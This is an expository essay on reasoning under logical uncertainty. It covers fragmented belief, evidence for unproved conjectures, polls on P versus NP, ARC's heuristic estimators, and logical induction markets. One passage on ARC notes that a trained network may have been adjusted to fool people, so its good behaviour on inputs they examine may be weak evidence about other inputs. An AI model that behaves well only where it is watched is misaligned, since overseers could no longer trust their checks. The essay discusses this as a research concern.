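If Watson gave the sentence a credence of 0.2 at first glance, the bet would seem to be worth £20. He decides to think about it and notices that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and later that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The whole sentence therefore requires both sun and wind, but also rules out having both. At each step, Watson conditions every row on what he has just noticed, and his credence in the sentence ends at 0. As with any other decision, he should choose whether to examine another part of the sentence by comparing the expected gain with the effort. Elga and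 Rayo can therefore criticise someone for failing to think, which Skipper and Bjerring's model doesn't allow.

Elga and Rayo call this a toy model. They credit Dogramaci with an example in which even its limited demands seem too strong. A poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. He has credence 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts. Under the model, he must immediately have credence 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but we wouldn't normally call him irrational if he needed a moment to work it out. It is also unclear how finely to divide situations into rows. With too many rows, the table only lists what the person would do in each situation and no longer explains why. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, includes among the open problems how to build such models and what standards to use in judging fragmented believers.

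### Rules that nobody can break

Pettigrew doesn't say how a person comes to rule out a world. Dogramaci (2018) argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that leaving this kind of question open can make a theory empty. He is criticizing a proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which replaces logically possible worlds with whatever worlds might be actual as far as the person is concerned.

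Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in "rain or snow". If she thinks it can't both rain and snow, the last figure should be 1. But we could instead interpret her as giving credence 1/4 to both happening. Dogramaci believes that such an interpretation is always available and always more plausible than calling her irrational. It is available even when the extra possibility is a contradiction, so nobody could ever break the rules of probability.

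In response, Williams suggested that other facts, such as the logic a person accepts, could limit what is possible for her. But someone who accepted classical logic and was confident of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem. Williams doesn't claim to have solved the problem for such remote truths.

Dogramaci's charge is persuasive when a person's own credences are the only guide to what she counts as possible. It has less force if something else decides the matter, such as whether she has understood a proof. His own rules depend on what a person is in a position to know. He takes from Hacking the idea that logical facts constrain only people who know them, and from Gilbert Harman the idea that nobody has to draw conclusions she has no interest in. One of his rules applies when you are considering two claims, p and q, and are in a position to know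 that p is not true unless q is. If your credence in q is lower than your credence in p, the rule requires you to use that knowledge to raise your credence in q or lower your credence in p until q is at least as probable as p. Dogramaci assumes that you are in a position to know what follows by a simple step, but not a remote theorem for which you have no proof. A student who is considering a proof that puts her in a position to know its conclusion can't excuse her doubts by saying that the conclusion might still be false.

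These rules for revising credences by reasoning leave the physicist some freedom. The rule about p and q doesn't require her to change anything, because her credence in B is already higher than her credence in A. Another rule requires her to be certain that A is not true without B. She could comply by scaling up her credences in the other three cases proportionally, which lowers her credence in A to 0.33, or by moving the 0.1 she gave to "A without B" to "A and B", which leaves her credence in A at 0.4. Garber had already pointed out that a rule leaves this choice open if it only requires people to restore coherence after learning of an entailment. Conditional credences might settle the matter, but Dogramaci leaves them to the companion paper *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*.

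### Information out of reach

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), thinks many of these models misdescribe the failure. He imagines making a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. A friend could explain the mistake by pointing out that after the opponent moves a bishop, Schwarz has only two replies, and both allow checkmate. Schwarz already had all this information, but he hadn't put it together in a form he could act on.

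Schwarz gives a similar example from arithmetic. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b), so it leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. When he explained this to his ten-year-old daughter, she already knew everything he told her.

Schwarz asks which impossible situation the chess player was supposed to have in mind. Neither one in which the bishop can't move nor one in which its move is no threat seems plausible. Skipper and Bjerring could answer that an impossible world may be an incomplete list of sentences, and that this one contains "the move is safe" but no explanation of why. This gives the player the right credence, but it doesn't explain his mistake, because we could use the same world to describe somebody who had never learned how bishops move.

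Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising, but still too crude. A typical chess player can combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fails when there are seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. In Elga and Rayo's model, whatever Watson notices remains available to him in every row, because they assume for simplicity that he has a perfect memory. A real player can consider eight facts one after another and still miss the checkmate. Elga and Rayo say they could relax the assumption, but Schwarz thinks combining facts is only part of the difficulty. People may also store information in a form that is hard to convert into the one they need, or lack an efficient way to find it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes fragmentation from an approach based on how people process representations.

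Schwarz isn't sure that a good general model exists, since these failures may depend on details of memory that have no simple description in terms of credences. This matters a great deal for explaining why people make mistakes, but less for someone betting on the 10^100th digit of pi, who can reasonably give each digit a credence of 1/10 whatever the details of her memory. Garber's calculator, impossible worlds and a row of Elga and Rayo's table can all represent those credences. But they could equally represent a credence of 1/2 that the digit is 7, and none of them explains why 1/10 is more reasonable.

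## How do mathematicians judge conjectures they cannot prove?

The rules of probability let a person be unsure of a theorem she hasn't worked out, but they don't help her much in choosing a credence. Mathematicians face this problem whenever they decide which unproved claims to rely on. Most are confident of Goldbach's conjecture, and most number theorists are confident of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and it would imply that the primes are spread very evenly.

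### Evidence short of proof

The mathematician George Pólya described how such confidence grows in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In his basic pattern, a conjecture A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. Bayes' rule agrees, since when A implies B it reduces to

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.5 in a conjecture A, and A implies B. If her credence in B was 0.95, learning that B is true raises her credence in A to only 0.53. If her credence in B was 0.6, her credence in A rises to 0.83. Pólya thought that such rules determine whether a credence should rise or fall, but not usually by how much.

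The simplest consequences of a conjecture are its individual cases. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes. The computation took about 782 years of single-core processor time, according to their project page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. By Pólya's pattern, most of these cases added almost nothing, since nobody expected the next one to fail. More impressively, no number came close to failing. For each even number, the program looked for the smallest prime that would work, and it never needed one above 9,781.

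Mathematicians also check a conjecture's less direct consequences. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that a generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without the hypothesis, which made the hypothesis somewhat more credible. Mathematicians argue by analogy too. In the 1940s André Weil proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and many regard his proof as evidence for the original.

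A conjecture can also gain support by surviving attempts to refute it. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a time limited by some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any one of thousands of known problems would show that P = NP. People have looked for one since the 1970s, often with strong commercial reasons. Their failure is evidence that P ≠ NP to the extent that they would have found a method if it existed.

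### Treating the primes as random

In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed studying the primes by replacing them with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x, which is about the proportion of numbers near x that are prime. For Goldbach's conjecture, take an even number n and split it into two parts. For most splits, both parts are of roughly the same size as n, so each is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the two events are independent, both parts are prime with probability 1/(ln n)². There are about n splits if order counts, so the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is about

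n / (ln n)²,

or half that if order doesn't count.

For n = 1,000,000 this gives about 2,620 pairs, ignoring order, but the true number is 5,402. The estimate is too low mainly because it ignores divisibility by small primes. For example, if two numbers add up to an even number and one is an odd prime, the other is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Hardy and Littlewood's formula corrects for all the small primes and gives about 5,390.

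Near 4 × 10^18, even the uncorrected estimate is about 10^15 pairs. If we treat each pair as an independent trial, the chance that all of them fail is about e^(−10^15). This chance falls so quickly as n grows that the expected number of exceptions among all larger even numbers is below 10^(−400 trillion).

That tiny figure depends mostly on the assumption that different pairs for the same n succeed or fail independently. The assumption that the two numbers in a pair are independent matters less, because it affects the average number of pairs, which people can correct and compare with actual counts. That average could be right even if a hidden pattern made every pair fail for a few values of n. Odd numbers show how a pattern can make every pair fail. The uncorrected calculation also predicts about 10^15 pairs for an odd number near 4 × 10^18. But one number in every pair is even, and 2 is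 the only even prime, so an odd n is a sum of two primes only if n − 2 is prime. About 95% of odd numbers this size are not sums of two primes.

It would therefore be a mistake to take 10^(−400 trillion) as one's credence that Goldbach's conjecture is false. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes the uncertainty within such a calculation from the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns it. Its example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The random model predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many. It predicts the same for primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. In an invented example, someone has credence 0.01 that mathematicians have missed a pattern that matters to Goldbach's conjecture, and credence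 0.1 that such a pattern would produce an exception. Her credence that the conjecture is false should then be about 0.001, almost entirely because the model might be wrong.

Heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without proving it, give the right answer for most cases of Fermat's last theorem but the wrong one for cubes. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is above 2. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for it that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971, over 20 years before Wiles's proof. There are about X² choices of a and b between X and 2X, and a number near Xⁿ is an nth power with probability of roughly 1/X^(n−1), so the expected number of solutions in this range is about X^(3−n). For n = 4 and above, this number shrinks so fast as X grows that solutions among large numbers are very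 unlikely. For n = 3, it stays the same each time X doubles, which implies infinitely many solutions. Mathematicians have known since the 18th century that there are none. The estimate is wrong here because it doesn't account for the structure of cubes.

### When checked cases mislead

The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total, M(x), over the whole numbers up to x that are not divisible by a square above 1. Each number with an even number of prime factors adds 1 to the total, and each with an odd number subtracts 1. The conjecture is that M(x) is always smaller in size than √x when x is above 1. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) surveys its history. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and called the claim very probable. Robert von Sterneck computed further values, some for x as large as 5 million, and proposed a limit half as large for x above 200. He called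 it an "unproved, but extremely probable number-theoretic law".

Von Sterneck's limit fails at 7,725,038,629. Mertens' own limit holds comfortably for every number up to 10^14, and between 200 and 10^14 the absolute value of M(x) never exceeds 0.571√x. Yet in 1985 Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x for some x, without finding a particular one. Thirty years later, te Riele could say only that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^(1.004 × 10^33), a number with about 4 × 10^32 digits.

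The ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of waves in ln x, one for each zero of the zeta function. The largest wave has a height of only about 0.18, so the 54 largest would have to peak almost exactly together to push the ratio past 1 on their own. A search up to 10^14 covers values of ln x only up to 32, which gives the waves few chances to line up. Odlyzko and te Riele searched directly for values of ln x at which 70 of the waves nearly line up.

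By then, experts had good reasons to doubt the conjecture. Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 how the zeros could force large values of M(x). Paul Bateman and colleagues later proved that if the ratio stays within any fixed limits, infinitely many simple equations must connect the zeros. They looked for such equations and found none. A conjecture becomes less credible when it implies something that seems unlikely, which is the reverse of Pólya's pattern.

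The primes provide another example. The function π(x) counts the primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth estimate of that count, obtained by integrating 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li gives about 78,628. The estimate is too high for every x from 2 to 10^19, but in 1914 Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The earliest known crossing is near 1.4 × 10^316. The effect that eventually pushes π(x) above li(x) grows relative to the effect that keeps it below only about as fast as ln ln ln x, which is just 1.3 at 10^19.

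Random models can fail too. Cramér's model predicts that a stretch of length (ln x)³ just above x contains close to (ln x)² primes once x is large enough. Helmut Maier proved this false in 1985. No matter how large x gets, some later stretches contain more primes than predicted by at least a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer. The same holds for any power larger than the cube. The model fails because it ignores divisibility by small primes, and some stretches have unusually many numbers that no small prime divides. According to Christiano and colleagues, mathematicians usually trust the model only for "global" questions, and decide informally which questions those are. Goldbach's conjecture seems to be one, since the pairs of numbers that add up to n come from the whole range up to n.

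Checked cases are weak evidence when the relevant behaviour changes on a scale such as ln x or ln ln ln x, because all the numbers a computer can check lie close together on that scale. They are much stronger evidence when a separate argument predicts that counterexamples become less likely as the numbers grow. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has such an argument. A hundred can be written this way with 6 different pairs of primes, a million with 5,402, and even numbers near 10^10 with many millions, about as many as Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts. No comparable argument supported the Mertens conjecture, which said that a certain running total of 1s and −1s, taken up to x, always stays between −√x and √x. If coin tosses decided whether to add or subtract 1, the total would pass √x again and again.

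### Three polls on P versus NP

Mathematicians rarely record how confident they are, but Gasarch has run three polls, mostly of computer scientists, and compares them in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The last column of the table leaves out people who did not choose a side.

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, share of all replies | P ≠ NP, share of those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
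| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

The rise from 61% to 88% is weak evidence of growing confidence, because the split among those who chose a side barely changed. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know. Gasarch used an online form in 2019 and suspects that people felt obliged to tick "yes" or "no".

None of the polls used a random sample. For the first, Gasarch (2002) posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had. In 2019 he reported separately on people known to have thought seriously about the problem, and 99% of these experts said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of everyone else. These percentages don't fit the poll's totals. If the other 1% was a single expert, at least 67 of the 124 respondents were experts and at most 57 were not. Since 13% of 57 is about 7, only about 8 people in all would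 have chosen P = NP, but the reported total was 15.

The polls also count how many people give each answer, not how confident each person is. Lance Fortnow and Dmytro Taranovsky both answered that P ≠ NP, although Fortnow compared believers in P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive, while Taranovsky wrote of "substantial uncertainty".

One of Gasarch's questions does give some evidence about respondents' credences. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected researchers telling them that someone had resolved the problem, without saying which way. Of the 89 who replied, 17 switched to P = NP. Switching can be reasonable, because someone might find a clever algorithm at any time, while a proof that P ≠ NP seems far off. Someone with credence 0.9 in P ≠ NP should switch if she thinks a resolution by now was more than nine times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. Some of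 those who didn't switch pointed out that the three researchers all believe P ≠ NP.

Claimed proofs are a poor guide to what mathematicians believe. Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of 116 attempts to settle whether P = NP. The blog post *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counted 62 that claimed P = NP and 49 that claimed P ≠ NP. The post suggests that it may be easier to imagine having found one method that works than having ruled out all of them.

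### Rules for heuristic arguments

Christiano and colleagues would like a formal standard for heuristic arguments, like the one for proofs. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a statement and any number of arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could change. Its estimates should be consistent with any proof it is given and unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and it should treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

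A small circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, illustrates the difficulty. Treating every component as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, because two of the components share an input. A good estimator would correct its estimate when given an argument that points out the shared input, but a misleading argument would not move it to a wrong answer. The paper lists six desirable properties and reports that no known estimator has all of them. Other formal approaches, such as logical induction, might learn to rely on heuristic arguments from their track record, but would not identify a good one when first given it.

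All three authors were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such methods to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a narrower goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. Suppose a rough structural argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on the sample would estimate 1. ARC's estimator should return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

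ARC is therefore much stricter than Pólya, who counted every checked case as slight evidence for the rest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher explains that training has heavily adjusted a network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so its good behaviour on the inputs they examine may be weak evidence about its behaviour on others. Nothing has adjusted the primes to fool people, so checked cases are safer evidence in number theory, though Mertens' conjecture shows that they can mislead even there.

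The clearest result so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which covers simple, untrained networks with random weights. If the network is wide enough, ARC's method estimates its average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that the estimator has to take into account. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires. A mathematician still has to judge whether a heuristic argument for a famous conjecture is good.

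### Conjectures settled in 2025 and 2026

Newly settled conjectures can test expert opinion if someone recorded it beforehand, which is unusual. The blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) describes data on problems other than P versus NP as scant, so for those we have to rely on what specialists are generally said to have believed. In February 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl posted a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Most specialists had expected it to be true. In the same month Hannah Cairo posted a counterexample to the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, which is about how waves concentrate. Many specialists had believed that conjecture too.

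AI systems may soon supply many more cases. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. They are best treated as claims for now. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People must still confirm that the Lean statement matches what the paper claims to prove. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.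 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This agrees with what most number theorists believe, since it follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Another contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would mean that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Opinion on that conjecture had been much more divided than on P versus NP. Infobae reports that some of the results contradict what experts believed. If they hold up, these results would tell us the most about expert judgement,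 but there is no published count of them.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well. Experts may judge conjectures an AI system can settle more or less accurately than those it can't, so their record on the published results could differ a lot from their record on the full list.

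A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, said he marks a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution.

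## How can a calculation with one right answer be given a probability?

Mathematicians judge informally how likely a conjecture is to be true, and two people with the same evidence may disagree. Researchers have built methods that calculate such probabilities by fixed rules. Logical induction assigns a probability to every claim in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time. Probabilistic numerics estimates the answer to one numerical problem at a time, such as finding the area under a curve, and gives an error bar with it. In both cases, the right answers are fixed from the start, and the probabilities change because a computer does more calculation.

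### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, picture a reasoner who keeps a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence of arithmetic and a column for each day. Every day she fills in a new column with her current probabilities. A slow "deductive process" also publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to give high probabilities to sentences the process will eventually prove, and low probabilities to those it will refute, long before the process reaches them.

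Her probabilities also serve as prices. If she writes 0.3 beside a sentence, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 30 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if false. This is close to de Finetti's definition of credence, except that she has to trade in every sentence every day.

The people she trades with are imaginary. Each "trader" is a computer program that uses the prices through day n to decide how many shares to buy or sell. It has to be efficient, meaning its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. It doesn't need to determine which sentences are true. One of the paper's examples compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other.

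The value of a trader's shares may not be known yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it for every way of labelling the sentences "true" or "false" that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Each later purchase brings a guaranteed gain of 50 cents, so the trader's total gain has no limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but don't determine which. Ten shares in each, at 20 cents and 30 cents, cost $5 altogether and are worth at least $10.

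A reasoner is called a logical inductor if its sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no efficient trader exploits those prices. The traditional betting argument is much stricter, because under it even one sure loss is irrational. A logical inductor may sell a ticket on Peirce's law for 90 cents and lose 10 cents, but it can't offer the same deal every day, because a simple program could keep accepting. Like Hacking, Garrabrant and colleagues count possibilities that the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out. They also limit how much computing the traders can do.

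### How the algorithm sets prices

The main difficulty in satisfying the criterion is that the traders see the day's prices before they trade, so the algorithm has to choose prices that suit trades which depend on those prices. For example, the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price.

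Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices, so a very small change in price can't cause a large change in the number of shares traded. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then make no trade at some price in between.

Suppose we set prices against a single trader by raising each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowering it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. For instance, if the trader buys 0.4 − p shares at price p (and sells when that number is negative), the price that stays the same is 0.4, where it doesn't trade. If the trader always buys one share, the price is 1. At such prices the trader can't make a profit, because it buys only shares that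 cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing.

The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these ideal prices that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from its day-n trades, whichever sentences are true. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than a dollar.

The last step is to replace the single trader with all the efficient ones. The algorithm goes through a list of them, adding one more each day, and combines them into a "trading firm" as follows:

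- It runs each trader with every budget of 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
- It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b). The losses of all the traders together then can't exceed $2.
- It sets each day's prices against the firm's combined trades.

If a trader on the list could make unlimited gains with limited losses, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the other traders together can lose only $2. But the firm gains less than a dollar in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

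### Why the price of a digit settles near one tenth

Take a sequence of claims about pi. The nth claim is that the digit in position A(n) is a 7, where A is a function that grows extremely fast. The paper uses the Ackermann function, which makes even the fourth position far too large a number to write out. A program can easily write down the nth claim by day n, but the deductive process won't settle it until much later.

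Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these claims at 7 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait until the digit is known, and then buy another. If one tenth of the digits the trader bets on are 7s, it pays 7 cents for shares that are worth an average of 10 cents. It gains about $30 from a thousand purchases, and its long-run gains have no limit. Waiting for each result keeps its possible losses small. If the reasoner instead keeps pricing the claims at 50 cents, a trader can sell shares and gain an average of 40 cents on each. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

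This argument needs an assumption about the digits, because the first trader buys only when the price is low, and the reasoner might have set low prices precisely where the digit wasn't a 7. The theorem assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of these claims in which the long-run share of 7s isn't one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues call digits that meet this condition pseudorandom. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are. If an efficient rule for predicting them exists, some trader uses it, and the prices will come to reflect it.

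Unlike Garber's calculator and the impossible-worlds models, logical induction gives a reason to prefer a credence of 1/10 that a digit is 7 to a credence of 1/2. A reasoner who stays at 1/2 for digit after digit loses without limit to a very simple betting strategy. The reason depends on how much computing is available, since the digits look random only to someone who can't work them out in time. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the claim that it is 7 moves to 0 or 1.

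### What else the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same criterion. The price of each sentence eventually settles, because a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for sentences the axioms prove, 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for all others.

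A logical inductor can become confident in theorems sooner than it would by waiting for their proofs. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't find a proof of that theorem until vastly later. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

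Prices also become consistent with logical relationships over time. Suppose a program takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. A logical inductor may be unable to predict the output for the nth input, but its day-n prices for the three possibilities will add up to nearly 1 when n is large. A logical inductor could make the same mistake as the physicist who gave credence 0.1 to "A without B" although A entails B, but it could not keep making mistakes of that size in an endless series of cases that an efficient program can list.

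Logical inductors also have a form of calibration, the match between stated credences and the share of claims that prove true. If a logical inductor prices claims in a sequence near 80 cents infinitely often, and the share of those claims that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. If the share never settles, even sensible probabilities can look badly calibrated. Suppose that whether a remote digit of pi is even determines the first claim in a sequence, another such digit determines the next 10 claims, another the next 100, and so on. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every claim a probability of one half. But if the billion claims in the tenth group are all true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true. If the ten billion in the next group are all false, the share drops to 10% or less. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still learns to price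 such claims near 50 cents if the digits are unpredictable enough.

A logical inductor can also price claims about its own prices. One example is a sequence of claims, one for each day, each stating that its own price that day is below 50 cents. The prices of these claims approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will be on. A claim's current price also comes to match the inductor's expected value for its price on a later day, because a predictable rise would be a reason to raise the price now.

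### What the criterion leaves open

The logical induction criterion constrains prices only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with 0 still leaves a logical inductor, because traders can win only a limited amount over any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore price "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" at 99 cents today without violating the criterion, so long as she improves later. The criterion doesn't explain why she should avoid this mistake today, although it does explain why she can't keep making that kind of mistake about such digits.

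No computer program can predict how long the improvement will take for every theorem. Such a program would have to take any theorem and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, and give a date after which the theorem's price will stay above that level. It could then be used to tell which sentences are theorems, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem eventually stays some distance below a dollar. Church and Turing's work rules this out for theories that can describe computer programs.

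The algorithm is also extremely slow. It searches through lists of fractions for suitable prices and tests each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences the traders trade. The number of combinations doubles with each extra sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods that combine the advice of several predictors. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

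The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on, and someone who needs to know about one particular digit can't direct its computation there. It is hard to see why a given price has changed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

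There is a further limit if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it. The deductive process will confirm it for one even number after another, and the probability of each case will go to 1, but the probability of the conjecture itself will stay below 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both become certain of every general claim whose cases all hold and have fully consistent beliefs in the limit, and they chose consistency.

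### Learning which bets to take

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its payoff (between 0 and 1), and then learns the actual payoff of that option only. The agent also considers "hypotheses", programs that recommend an option and promise a payoff.

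The theory imposes two conditions. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its payoffs on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher payoff than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by choosing what it recommends. The agent may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the payoffs in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

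Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a guaranteed amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and an option that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed amount and promises exactly that payoff. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent can reject it only a limited number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate in each round must therefore be at least the guaranteed amount.

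Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis yields 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of a hypothesis that promises 0.499, and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in the rounds with a guarantee of 0.3 and be at least 0.6 in the others, for an average of at least 0.55. By the first condition, it must receive that much. It would average 0.5 by always taking the digit and 0.45 by always taking the guarantee. The agent can get 0.55 only by taking the digit when the guarantee is 0.3 and the guarantee when it is 0.6, with increasingly rare exceptions.

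The agent thus learns to treat an unpredictable digit like a fair coin, without needing a market or a price for every sentence, though it may choose badly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell us in practice what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. Part of the difficulty is that, for any single claim, one of two trivial programs, "bet that it's true" and "bet that it's false", is already as good as a program can be. Only settling the claim can show which one, so a learning rule needs more than one case to distinguish a good method from a lucky guess.

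### An integral as an unknown quantity

Numerical analysts have long had to estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly. A common one is an integral, the area under a curve. Suppose an engineer wants the average value of a function f between 0 and 1, which equals its integral over that range. Each value of f takes an hour to compute, so she has time to compute only a few and has to estimate the rest.

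The statistician Persi Diaconis, in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), treated this as a problem of statistical inference, an idea he traced to Henri Poincaré in 1896. The method starts with a probability distribution over the functions that f might be and treats each computed value of f as data. Bayes' rule then gives a new distribution over functions, and with it a distribution for the integral. The mean of that distribution is the estimate, and its standard deviation is the error bar.

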